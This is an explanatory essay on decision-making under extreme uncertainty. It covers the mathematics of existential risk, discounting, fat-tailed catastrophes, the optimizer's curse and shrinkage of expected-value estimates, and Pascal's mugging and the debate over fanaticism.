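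The expected length of the future depends heavily on the size of the steady risk, though. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* describes a risk of only 0.001% per thousand years. At that risk, humanity has a 0.0045% chance of surviving a billion years, but its expected future is still about 100 million years.

### The time of perils

Many people who think extinction is likely this century expect the danger to pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that every civilisation enters a dangerous period when it invents powerful technology, and becomes much safer if it learns to manage it. On this *time of perils* hypothesis, risk stays at r for N centuries and then drops to a much lower level, s. A programme that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth:

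f × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × (1 − s)/s centuries

The part before the plus sign covers the dangerous centuries and can never exceed f. The rest is the increase in the chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the expected length of the safe future. Thorstad calculates the value, in centuries, of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
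|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Humanity could expect Bostrom's billion years only if the later risk were about 1 in ten million per century. If the risk fell that far after two dangerous centuries, the programme would be worth 160,000 centuries, so the hypothesis restores the large number, but only if the danger ends soon. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on getting through the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time.

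Writers have suggested three reasons why the risk might fall so far and so quickly. Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that even if the world's large countries united, humanity's survival would matter at most about twenty times more to the people in charge, because several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population. Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model predicts that richer societies will spend more on safety, since extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. But in that model consumption causes the danger, whereas most people who fear extinction blame new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, which they don't. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates this century's risk from all natural causes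 at only 1 in 10,000, compared with a total risk of 1 in 6.

Thorstad leaves aside a further argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every risk. This is a large gap because someone who thinks AI is the main danger may well think that surviving its arrival would remove most of the danger for good.

The hypothesis can affect the average even if it is unlikely. Someone who gives only 1% credence to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 1 in ten million should still value the programme at about 1,600 centuries. Thorstad shows that the large number depends on one forecast and gives good reasons to doubt it, but doubt alone doesn't reduce the expected value to f centuries. The research group Rethink Priorities compared many patterns of future risk and population growth, found astronomical value in only a few,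 and concluded that nobody should have much confidence in any single estimate. Whether such small credences should determine decisions is a separate problem.

### Will the future be good?

All these calculations assume that the average future life is worth living. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) questions this assumption. It points out that economic forecasts become unreliable within about ten years, and that even climate and population projections rarely extend beyond 130 years. It argues that if people know nothing about conditions in a million years, they should treat good and bad futures as equally likely. The expected value of the long-term future would then be zero, and preventing extinction would be worth roughly as much as saving the lives of the people who would die in it.

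That result holds only if good and bad futures balance exactly. If they are equally large and the chance of a good one is 51%, the expected value is 2% of the full amount, or 2 × 10¹⁴ lives using Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶. At 49%, the expected value is equally large but negative, so extinction would count as a benefit. Ignorance about the distant future is therefore a better reason to distrust the sign of the expected value than to set that value at zero. Such ignorance is no reason to ignore the deaths of people alive today, which are bad on almost any view.

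### Discounting for time

Economists usually give future benefits less weight than present ones. Weitzman uses a standard formula for the yearly discount rate:

discount rate = δ + η × g − ½ × η² × s²

Here δ is *pure time preference*, the extra weight people give to the present simply because it comes sooner. The growth rate of consumption is g, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Uncertainty in growth, s, lowers the discount rate because people save more when the future is less certain. With δ at 1%, η at 2, and both g and s at 2%, the discount rate is about 4.9%.

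Most of that rate comes from growth. Growth is a good reason to discount money, since a dollar will matter less to richer descendants, but it isn't a reason to discount their lives. Only δ, the rate of pure time preference, discounts lives, and even a small δ has drastic effects. At 0.1% a year, an endless future counts for no more than 1,000 years at today's value. At 1%, one death today is as bad as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now. Many philosophers reject pure time preference because they don't see why the date of a death should matter.

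Doubt about whether future people will exist is easier to defend as a reason for discounting than pure time preference. An extinction risk of 20% per century reduces the weight of future benefits by about 0.2% a year. Thorstad notes that people who don't want the distant future to dominate today's decisions can rely on this risk instead.

### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

Even someone who ignores the distant future may find that the expected loss has no limit. Suppose that utility is −1 divided by consumption, with today's consumption set at 1. This matches Weitzman's preferred η of 2. Each tenfold fall in consumption then makes things about ten times worse, and the total depends on how quickly the probabilities shrink. Here are two invented cases:

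| Consumption falls to | Loss of utility | Chance, thinning slowly | Added to expected loss | Chance, thinning fast | Added to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9 | 1% | 0.09 | 1% | 0.09 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 0.1% | 0.099 | 0.01% | 0.0099 |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 0.01% | 0.0999 | 0.0001% | 0.000999 |

If the probabilities fall slowly, each additional row adds about 0.1, so the total keeps growing as rows are added. If they fall quickly, the total never exceeds 0.102.

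Weitzman argued that when evidence is limited, the probability of a disaster tends to fall more slowly with its size than the harm rises. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve. If the analyst knows how wide the curve is, extreme outcomes are so rare that they hardly matter. If she has to estimate the width from past data, she must average over many possible widths, including a few very large ones that make disaster much more likely. The averaged curve has a *fat tail*, with probabilities that fall only as a power of the size of the disaster, while the harm rises exponentially. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes the probabilities fall fast enough to offset the rising harm.

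This is the core of Weitzman's *dismal theorem*, which strictly concerns how much people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. Weitzman keeps that amount finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he ties to the value of civilisation. Under the theorem, the amount grows without limit as that value does. He accepted that cutting off the worst outcomes removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on where the cutoff is, and nobody knows the right place for it.

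He applied the theorem to climate change, guessing that a doubling of greenhouse gases had a 5% chance of eventually warming the planet by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of warming it by more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude".

The economist William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, disputed both Weitzman's figures and how widely his theorem applies. Weitzman had averaged the upper limits of 22 studies, but properly combining independent studies should narrow the range. Nordhaus used 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue for an upper bound of about 12°C. He also objected to any utility function that makes zero consumption infinitely bad, because under such a function the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance of hitting.

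A fat tail isn't sufficient either. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the theorem holds only if η is more than one plus the tail's exponent, which is larger when the probability of disasters falls faster with their size. He found exponents of roughly 2 to 4 for falls in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. With an exponent of 3, η would have to be above 4, about twice Weitzman's value. These data are useful evidence about wars and depressions but weak evidence about a global catastrophe, because each country could still trade with a mostly intact world and none of them disappeared.

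Nordhaus's most practical point is that the theorem includes no policies. If no spacecraft could deflect the largest asteroids, the expected loss from them might be infinite and still have no bearing on how much to spend.

Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technicalities. Nordhaus thought the theorem a useful warning and suggested a way to check whether it matters in a given case. A planner who prepares for the worst earthquake in a hundred years might ban building within 100 metres of a fault. She can repeat the analysis for earthquakes that happen once in a thousand years, then once in ten thousand. If the distance levels off, she can safely ignore anything rarer. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, the rule she adopts will depend on the worst earthquake she is willing to consider.

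## Why are the largest expected-value estimates usually too high?

When people compare many options and choose the one with the highest expected value, that option is usually worth less than its estimate, even if the analysts were careful and had no tendency to guess too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and proposed a correction.

### How choosing the highest estimate creates a bias

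Suppose a foundation is considering three projects, each of which would save exactly 100 lives. Its analysts, who don't know this, estimate each project separately, with errors that follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 lives. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would average 100 if the analysts repeated it many times. But the foundation funds the project with the highest estimate, which is usually one whose error happened to be favourable. The highest of three draws from a bell curve is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so on average the foundation will expect to save about 117 lives but save only 100. With 30 projects, the highest estimate would be about two standard deviations too high, so the foundation would expect to save about 140 lives. Muehlhauser (2011) quotes the two-standard-deviation figure in *The Optimizer’s Curse and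 How to Beat It*.

The bias doesn't require a bell curve or equal projects. Write V for a project's estimate and μ for its true value, and let c be the project the foundation chooses and b the one that is really best. V_c is at least as high as V_b, or the foundation would have chosen b. And μ_c is no higher than μ_b. Therefore:

V_c − μ_c ≥ V_b − μ_b

The right-hand side is the error in one particular project's estimate, which averages zero. The left-hand side, the foundation's disappointment, therefore can't average below zero, and it averages above zero whenever errors can change which project ranks first.

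Real differences between the projects make the disappointment smaller. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. When the gap between neighbours equals one standard deviation of the estimation error, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, and the chance of choosing the best option is 73%. Doubling the gap reduces the disappointment to 0.21 and raises the chance of choosing the best option to 92%. A simulation error in the original paper had led to disappointment figures of only 0.22 and 0.05.

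The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that a disappointed optimizer hasn't necessarily made a bad decision. The foundation lost nothing by its choice, since all three projects were equally good. Choices do get worse when some estimates are much less reliable than others. One of Muehlhauser's readers imagined ten boxes of gold coins. The label on the first box is exact and reads 50. The labels on the other nine are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of them reads 60. All nine boxes hold 45 coins, so anyone who trusts the labels picks the box marked 60 and gets five fewer coins than the first box holds. Unreliable estimates are more likely to be far off in either direction, and picking the highest estimate favors those that are far too high.

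Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found that published research is widely exposed to this bias. They examined 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that used data to design a better policy and reported how much it would gain. In 53 of them, the researchers measured the gain with the same kind of model that had chosen the policy, and in 35 they used exactly the same model. Bastani and colleagues also simulated a programme that sends refugees to the cities where a model predicts they will find work. They built the simulation so that no assignment could do better than chance, but the usual method still showed employment gains of about 60%. Published estimates for such programmes range from 22% to 75%. Those programmes may have real gains, but this method would have produced large estimates even if they had none.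 Splitting the data and fitting a second model to check the first doesn't solve the problem, because both models can have the same errors.

### Deriving the correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence about the true value and combine it with a prior. This is *shrinkage*, which means pulling a noisy estimate towards the prior, and pulling harder the noisier it is. Suppose that before the analysis, the foundation's beliefs about a project's true value v follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation τ. The analysts' estimate X has an error with standard deviation σ. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each v by the probability of getting X if v is true:

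P(v | X) ∝ exp[−(v − m)² / 2τ²] × exp[−(X − v)² / 2σ²]

The product is another bell curve, so its mean is at its peak. At the peak the two pulls balance, which means that (v − m)/τ² = (X − v)/σ². Solving for v gives:

corrected value = m + w × (X − m), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The weight w is the share of the variation in estimates that comes from real differences between projects. Suppose the foundation thinks that projects save 100 lives on average, with a standard deviation of 20. An estimate of 140 with a standard error of 20 then shrinks to 120, and with an error of 40 it shrinks to 108. A second project with an estimate of 115 and an error of only 5 shrinks to 114, which puts it ahead of the first project if the first has an error of 40. When every estimate has the same error and the same prior, shrinking changes the forecasts but not their order.

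If the prior and the assumed error distribution are right, the project with the highest corrected value will, on average, be worth that much. Each corrected value is already the mean of the project's true value given all the estimates, so using those same estimates to pick the highest adds no bias.

### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, used this formula to argue against donors who rank charities by rough calculations. His 2011 GiveWell essay, *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*, begins with beer ratings. The website BeerAdvocate gives every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars, much as Laplace's rule adds two imaginary years to a record. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

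For charities, Karnofsky imagines someone whose experience suggests that the value of an action has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. She then reads that some action is worth X, in an estimate so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X. He therefore sets the standard deviation of the error at X as well. The weight is 1/(1 + X²), and the corrected value is:

X × 1/(1 + X²) = X / (X² + 1)

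An estimate of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and an estimate of 100 to about 0.01. Once the estimate X exceeds 1, a larger estimate produces a smaller adjusted value. Karnofsky was arguing against the common defence that even if an estimate is 99.99% likely to be worthless, the remaining 0.01% is enough. Under that defence, an estimate of a million is still worth 100, while under his formula it is worth one millionth. He applied the same reasoning to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger threatens unimaginable harm unless paid.

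The result depends heavily on how fast the error grows:

| Estimate X | Corrected value if the error is X | If the error is √X | If the error is always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 50 |

If the error grows like the square root of the estimate, the corrected value still rises slightly with the estimate but never exceeds 1. If the error grows more slowly than that, the corrected value rises without limit. So the formula doesn't penalize an estimate merely for being large. Karnofsky (2014) writes in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* that he would happily pay $1 for a *reliable* 10-in-N chance of saving N lives, however large N was.

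The argument is compatible with maximising expected value. Toby Ord noted in a comment on the 2011 essay that it is an argument against using raw estimates in place of correctly calculated expected values. Dario Amodei, who did the mathematics for Karnofsky, thought the practical objection was broader. He replied that expected value might be the right goal, but written calculations of it are often so crude that rules of thumb work better, and people forget the caveats once they have numbers in front of them.

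### Heavier tails

*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a 2013 reply, argues that Karnofsky's prior assumes the conclusion. Under a bell curve, a value ten standard deviations above the mean is about 10²² times less likely than the mean, and no ordinary evidence can overcome those odds. The reply also cites Yudkowsky's objection to a Karnofsky chart in which an estimate of 10 with an error of 1 shrinks to 5. If the prior and the error were both right, an estimate that high would turn up less than once in a trillion tries. Anyone who gets one should suspect that the prior or the error is wrong instead of settling on 5.

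Karnofsky held that his conclusions also apply to a *log-normal* prior, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve and a few projects are many times better than the rest, but this is true only if the error grows fast enough with the size of the claim. Suppose a typical project is worth 1, and both the true values and the errors commonly vary by a factor of about three in either direction. A claim of 10 then shrinks to 4.4, a claim of 100 to 14 and a claim of 1,000 to 44. The largest claims shrink most but still rank highest. If instead a claim of 100 could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, and a claim of 1,000 by a factor of 1,000, they shrink to 2.4 and 2.3. Both are close to the prior average of 1.9, which fits the pattern Karnofsky described.

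The reply cites asteroid surveys as evidence that hugely valuable projects exist. An impact large enough to cause extinction happens about once in 100 million years, a one-in-a-million chance per century. For roughly $100 million, astronomers ruled out an imminent one. By the essay's rough arithmetic, each $10,000 spent saved, in expectation, one living person and a ten-billionth of humanity's future. Aid that saves a life for $1,000 does ten times as much for people alive now, so the survey was the better purchase only if that fraction of the future is worth at least about ten lives. The example is good evidence against a prior that rules out enormous value. It is weaker evidence about speculative projects, because the frequency of impacts is unusually well known.

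### Who can justify a prior?

An invented example from the same essay shows how much the prior matters. A charity hopes to invent "metawidgets", which have a 49.99% chance of being worth 0, a 50% chance of being worth 1, and a 0.01% chance of being worth 100. An analyst gets the right answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the three values at random. She is therefore four times as likely to report 100 if that is the true value as if it isn't, but her reporting it raises the expected value only from 0.51 to 0.54. If the prior chance of 100 had been 1%, the expected value after the same report would have been 4.4.

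Real priors are at least as uncertain. David Barry, commenting on GiveWell's essay, took a published estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed it described one of the top 5% of charities. The typical charity would then save a life for $4,500 if charities' cost-effectiveness mostly varies within a factor of 10,000, but for $260 if it mostly varies within a factor of 10.

*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, written by a former GiveWell analyst for Coverage Critic, argues that Smith and Winkler's correction suits an organisation with long records of both its estimates and their outcomes, but most charitable programmes have no such records, and new causes can't have them. Karnofsky would rely on an intuitive prior that he declines to write down. The analyst considers this sensible but not Bayesian, and objects that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". The analyst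 recommends using several different models and funding projects with observable results.

The usual reply is that leaving out the prior amounts to choosing one. In the formula, the corrected value equals X only if there is no error or τ is infinite. An infinite τ means that before seeing the estimate, the donor thought a project that saves a trillion lives was as plausible as one that saves ten, which hardly anyone believes. This reply works against people who take rough estimates literally, but it doesn't show which prior is right, and Coverage Critic could accept it and still refuse to use any formula.

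Karnofsky later argued that donors often don't need to know the prior's average. If an estimate is uncertain enough, combining it with the prior barely changes the prior, so the project is probably close to average, whatever the average is. But he worked with medians, because his fat-tailed distributions gave unrealistically high means. This weakens the argument, because expected value is a mean and the dispute is largely about whether rare, enormous successes should raise it.

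A donor may also shrink an estimate that the analyst has already shrunk. An analyst who thought 140 lives too good to be true may have reported 120. A donor who then applies the formula gets 110 and counts the same doubt twice. Before correcting an estimate, a donor therefore needs to know how much scepticism it already includes.

### Speculative projects and estimated harms

Donors can compare speculative and well-measured projects fairly only after shrinking the estimates for both, and the speculative project may still come out ahead. The 2013 reply quotes an estimate by Anna Salamon that research on AI risk saves eight living people per dollar in expectation, and treats such claims as either right or worthless. Compared with aid at $1,000 per life, the research would be the better buy if its estimate had more than a 1 in 8,000 chance of being right. That threshold depends on the figure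 of eight, which itself needs checking, so it may be harder to meet than it sounds.

Large estimates also shrink less when the evidence for them is better. The project estimate of 140, with an error of 40, shrank to 108. If four independent studies, each with that same error, all gave 140, the combined error would be 20 and the corrected value 120. But the studies must be independent and cover the whole chain of reasoning. Four studies of how well a vaccine works don't reduce the doubt about whether anyone will deliver it.

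Shrinkage also raises estimates that are below the average, as Ord pointed out, and it applies to harms as well as benefits. Suppose 30 threats each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and estimates of them are commonly wrong by a factor of ten either way. The highest estimate will typically be about 1 in 100. Someone who ranks threats by raw estimates will therefore tend to exaggerate the top one and to favour poorly understood threats. Surveys such as LEAP are a harder case, because the experts had presumably weighed their own priors before answering, and shrinking their 5% again could count the same doubt twice.

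A government judging a new technology should shrink its estimates of the benefits as well as the harms. Suppose analysts put the benefits at 100 and the harms at 150, the prior average for both is zero, and half the variation in each kind of estimate is error, so both estimates should be halved. If the government halves only the harms because it considers them speculative, it will compare benefits of 100 with harms of 75 and approve the technology, even though halving both would leave benefits of only 50.

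## Should tiny chances of enormous outcomes decide what we do?

Shrinkage corrects unreliable estimates, but a tiny chance of an enormous success can remain after the correction. Suppose a donor has made every correction she can justify and still thinks her gift has a one in a billion chance of saving a trillion lives. The gift would save 1,000 lives in expectation. Should she choose this gift over saving 900 people for certain?

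The oldest puzzle of this kind is the *St Petersburg game*. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. She wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The chance that the game ends on toss n is 1/2ⁿ and the prize is 2ⁿ dollars, so every possible ending adds $1:

expected value = 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

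A player who ranks bets by their expected winnings should give everything she owns to play the game once, even though it pays $4 or less three times in four.

Nearly all of that value comes from prizes nobody could pay. If the casino can pay at most 2⁴⁰ dollars, about $1.1 trillion, the game is worth only $41. Bernoulli's logarithmic utility also gives a modest answer, since someone with no other money would value the game at $4. But logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so a casino could restore the puzzle by offering prizes whose *utility* doubles with each toss, as the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934. The puzzle depends on utility having no limit. If nothing can be worth more than 1,000 units of utility, this game is worth about 11 units. Without a limit, the game is worth more than any prize it can pay, so a player who has just won would swap her winnings, whatever they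 were, for another game.

### Pascal's mugging

The problem can arise even without an infinite sum. In *Pascal's mugging*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in a 2007 blog post, a stranger threatens to use magic powers to kill more people than anyone could count unless he is given $5. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, the mugger promises Blaise Pascal a vast number of extra happy days in return for his wallet. If Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can deliver at one in 10²⁰, the mugger can promise 10³⁰ days, and he can always name a larger number. Pascal has to hand over the wallet if he maximises expected utility, sets no upper limit on utility and doesn't lower his probability estimate as fast as the promise grows.

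Perhaps his credence should fall that fast. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason. If one person can decide the fate of N others, then only about one person in N can be in that position, so anyone who seems to be in it should start with a prior of about 1/N that they are. The expected number of lives at stake is then about N × 1/N, or one, however large a number the mugger names.

This prior answers the mugger, but it also makes some possible truths almost impossible to believe. If the mugger claimed power over 10⁵⁰ people and then tore open the sky to prove it, a victim with this prior would still think a hallucination far more likely. The same penalty applies to less exotic claims. If 10¹⁶ people will live on Earth in the future, someone today who can affect whether they exist is in just such an unusual position, and the evidence that they can would have to overcome odds of 10¹⁶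 to 1. The prior also doesn't help someone who already knows the probability and has to decide how much weight to give it.

### Fifty thousand trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying man who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999. He accepts, and the devil offers a hundred years at 0.999². Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by only 0.1%, so each looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 trades, his chance of getting any extra years is less than one in 10²¹, and he dies that night.

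| Trades made | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 4,603 | 10⁴⁶⁰³ | 1% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Under expected value theory, he should accept every trade, because each one multiplies his expected years by 9.99. The problem extends beyond that theory. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking gambles must be reckless, timid or non-transitive.

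A theory is *reckless* if, for any finite good and any probability above zero, there is some finite prize so large that a chance of winning it with that probability is better than having the good for certain. Most later writers call this *fanaticism*. A theory is *timid* if, however small a drop in probability must be to count as "slight", there is some payoff and some slight drop that no increase in the payoff can make up for. A theory is *non-transitive* if it ranks A above B and B above C, but not A above C.

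The proof starts with a theory that is not timid. On some definition of "slight", such a theory always lets a big enough increase in the payoff make up for a slight drop in probability. Take any good x for certain and any tiny probability p. Beckstead and Thomas count the probabilities just above and just below any given one as close to it, so a finite number of slight drops leads from certainty down to p. If the payoff rises enough at each drop, each new gamble is better than the last. If the theory is also transitive, the final gamble, a chance p of some huge payoff, is better than x. This holds for any such x and p, so the theory is reckless.

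The obvious problem with giving up transitivity is that a trader could lead someone with circular preferences round the circle and charge for every exchange. Timidity is stranger than ordinary caution. Suppose a raffle ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and a win saves 1,000 lives. The prize is then changed so that a win saves 10,000 lives, except that 1% of wins save only 999. That is plainly an improvement. A second change raises the prize to 100,000 lives, or 998 in the bad cases. After 1,000 such changes, the ticket has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A theory that is timid about this drop from 10% to 9.9% has to rank the final ticket no higher than the original, so it must either deny that at least one of the changes is an improvement or give up transitivity as well.

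### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Many philosophers have treated fanaticism as an embarrassment for expected value theory. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that fanaticism is true even if expected value theory is false. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either to prevent one death from malaria for certain or to fund research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter that might one day support infinitely many happy minds. Wilkinson would rank the research higher even if its chance of success were 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. He admits that this is hard to accept but doesn't trust our instincts about small probabilities. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence that is wrong one time in 100 as on evidence that is wrong one time in a million.

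Wilkinson's *continuum argument* repeats the devil's trades with lives instead of years. It begins with one life saved for certain, moves to 10¹⁰ lives at a probability of 0.999999, then to still more lives at lower probabilities. He concedes that a determined opponent can refuse one of the steps, so he relies more on two other arguments.

The original *Egyptology objection* was aimed at the view that a world is better the higher its average well-being. On that view, whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which seems absurd. Wilkinson extends the objection to risk. Take a safe option that adds a value of v for certain, and a risky one that adds V with probability ε. Anyone who rejects fanaticism must hold that for some v and ε, the risky option is no better, however large V is. But the total value of the world also includes the past, and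 nobody knows exactly how good or bad the past was. Call that unknown amount B. For any target total u, the two options raise the chance of reaching it by:

safe option: P(u − v ≤ B < u)

risky option: ε × P(u − V ≤ B < u)

The safe option makes a difference only if history fell short of the target by no more than v. The risky one usually fails, but when it works it makes up any shortfall up to V. Suppose v is 1, V is 10,000 and ε is 1 in 1,000, and that B is about equally likely to take any value within 10,000 below the target. Then the risky option raises the chance of reaching the target by ten times as much as the safe one does.

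If B is uncertain enough, with heavy tails in both directions, and V is large enough, the risky option has a better chance of meeting any given target. It then *stochastically dominates* the safe option, meaning that its chance of reaching each level of value is at least as high, and for some levels higher. Hardly anyone denies that such an option is better. So a person who turned down the gamble when she considered it alone has to accept it once she includes her uncertainty about ancient Egypt, even though neither option affects ancient Egypt.

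In the *Indology objection*, the same conflict appears as an inconsistency over time. Suppose her uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley, where archaeologists have more left to discover. If she learned the exact value of B through years of research, she would again think the gamble no better than the safe option, because adding a known amount to both changes nothing. She already knows she would conclude this whatever the value turned out to be, yet she has to prefer the gamble until someone does the research.

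### The same trouble for fanatics

In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) replies that the general principles behind both arguments also count against fanaticism. The Egyptology argument seems to rely on *separability*, the principle that adding the same background to two options never changes which is better. Building on a result that Zachary Goodsell applied to population ethics, Russell shows that separability conflicts with stochastic dominance when the number of lives at stake has no limit.

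Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, gives a simple version. Option H starts a St Petersburg game for lives if a coin lands heads and does nothing if it lands tails. Option T does the reverse, so the two are equally good. Now suppose that the same coin and the same later tosses also decide how many people live in a distant galaxy, on the terms of option H. The chances of each total are:

| Total lives | H here, H far away | T here, H far away |
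|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Each further doubling | Half the previous chance | Half the previous chance |

Choosing T is now clearly better, because half the time it gives two lives instead of none. So fanatics' choices also depend on a distant galaxy that nobody can affect.

Fanatics also have their own version of the Indology problem. Suppose a fanatic must choose between two independent St Petersburg games, one with the standard prizes and one with every prize slightly larger. The second game is better. But once it has been played, its prize will be finite, and she would rather have the other game, still unplayed. So she knows before she chooses that she will regret taking the better game, whatever it pays.

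Wilkinson responds by narrowing the principle to say that an unaffected background makes no difference if it is statistically independent of the options. The background in the coin case is not independent, because one coin decides both parts. What happened in ancient Egypt is normally independent of a donor's choice today, and he shows that the narrower principle is enough to rebuild the Egyptology argument. He defends this principle by noting that learning the value of an independent background always leaves the same two options, both moved up or down by the same amount, so learning it could not reverse their ranking.

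This makes the argument consistent again, as far as anyone has shown, but it will persuade fewer people than the original did. Together with stochastic dominance, the narrower principle implies nearly every verdict of expected value theory, so it leaves almost no room for caution about risk in moral choices, as Wilkinson acknowledges. Someone who already doubts expected value theory therefore has a reason to doubt the principle. The charge of inconsistency over time is also much weaker when it can be made against both sides. Philosophers are still debating fanaticism, for example in *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (Bottomley and Williamson, 2024).

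Beckstead and Thomas point out another drawback of fanaticism, which is that a fanatic who thinks infinite goods are possible has to prefer any chance of one to any finite good. They imagine a future civilisation that could build a utopia but spends nearly all its resources looking for an infinite payoff, while growing ever more certain that there isn't one. Doubting fanaticism doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. If someone handles her uncertainty about moral theories by maximising expected utility across them, even a tiny credence in a reckless theory makes her own preferences reckless.

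### Limiting utility or ignoring small chances

The simplest solution is to put an upper limit on utility. Suppose that the utility of a world with N good lives is N / (N + 1 billion), which approaches but never reaches 1. If nobody else has ever lived, creating one life for certain is better than any gamble with less than about a one in a billion chance of success, however large the prize, so we can refuse the mugger. But if a trillion people have already lived well in another galaxy, one more life adds far less utility, and the cut-off falls to about one in a trillion. The right choice therefore depends on how many people have lived in that galaxy, which is the Egyptology objection in its original form.

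A ceiling also leads to strange choices near the top. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin toss that gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second toss gives 10⁸⁰ years on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is close to the ceiling, the first toss is better, because the extra second of misery counts for more than all the extra happy years. These results are odd but not contradictory. Russell notes that a bounded utility function satisfies both stochastic dominance and the rule against choices one is certain to regret, which fanaticism can't do.

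The other traditional response is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli, Daniel's cousin, suggested it in 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have revived it. Monton argues that maximising expected value works well over a long series of choices, but a person lives only once, and not for long enough to win a billion-to-one bet. Wilkinson replies that this argument applies better to a person's own life than to morality, because a great many people make moral choices and some of the long shots among them will succeed.

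Applying the rule is harder than it sounds. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, every result of a lottery with a million tickets falls below it, and nobody can ignore all of them. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, *tail discounting*, in which people ignore the very best and very worst outcomes up to a fixed total probability, except to break ties. But this version still ranks a chance of saving 10⁸⁰ lives below a chance of saving one life if the first chance is just under the threshold and the second is just over it. Small risks also add up. If someone considers 100,000 independent threats one at a time, and each has a 1 in 200,000 chance of happening, they will ignore them all, although there is a 39% chance that at least one will happen.

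The philosopher Christian Tarsney proposes a more modest requirement, that people only avoid choosing stochastically dominated options. Considered alone, a sure good and a long shot are then incomparable, so either choice is acceptable. But as in Wilkinson's argument, uncertainty about the rest of the universe makes many gambles with a higher expected value dominant. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney thinks that realistic uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is enough to do this for chances of one in a billion, and probably for much smaller ones. This would explain why people should take ordinary small risks seriously but may refuse the mugger.

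This way of rejecting fanaticism has drawbacks. It makes a person's duties depend on how unsure she is about other planets, and it leaves many pairs of options unranked. Russell calls it "half-hearted" because someone who accepts the mugger's deal makes no mistake either. Wilkinson also argues that any credence in a wide enough distribution of background value would extend the dominance to even smaller chances, leaving people little freedom to refuse.

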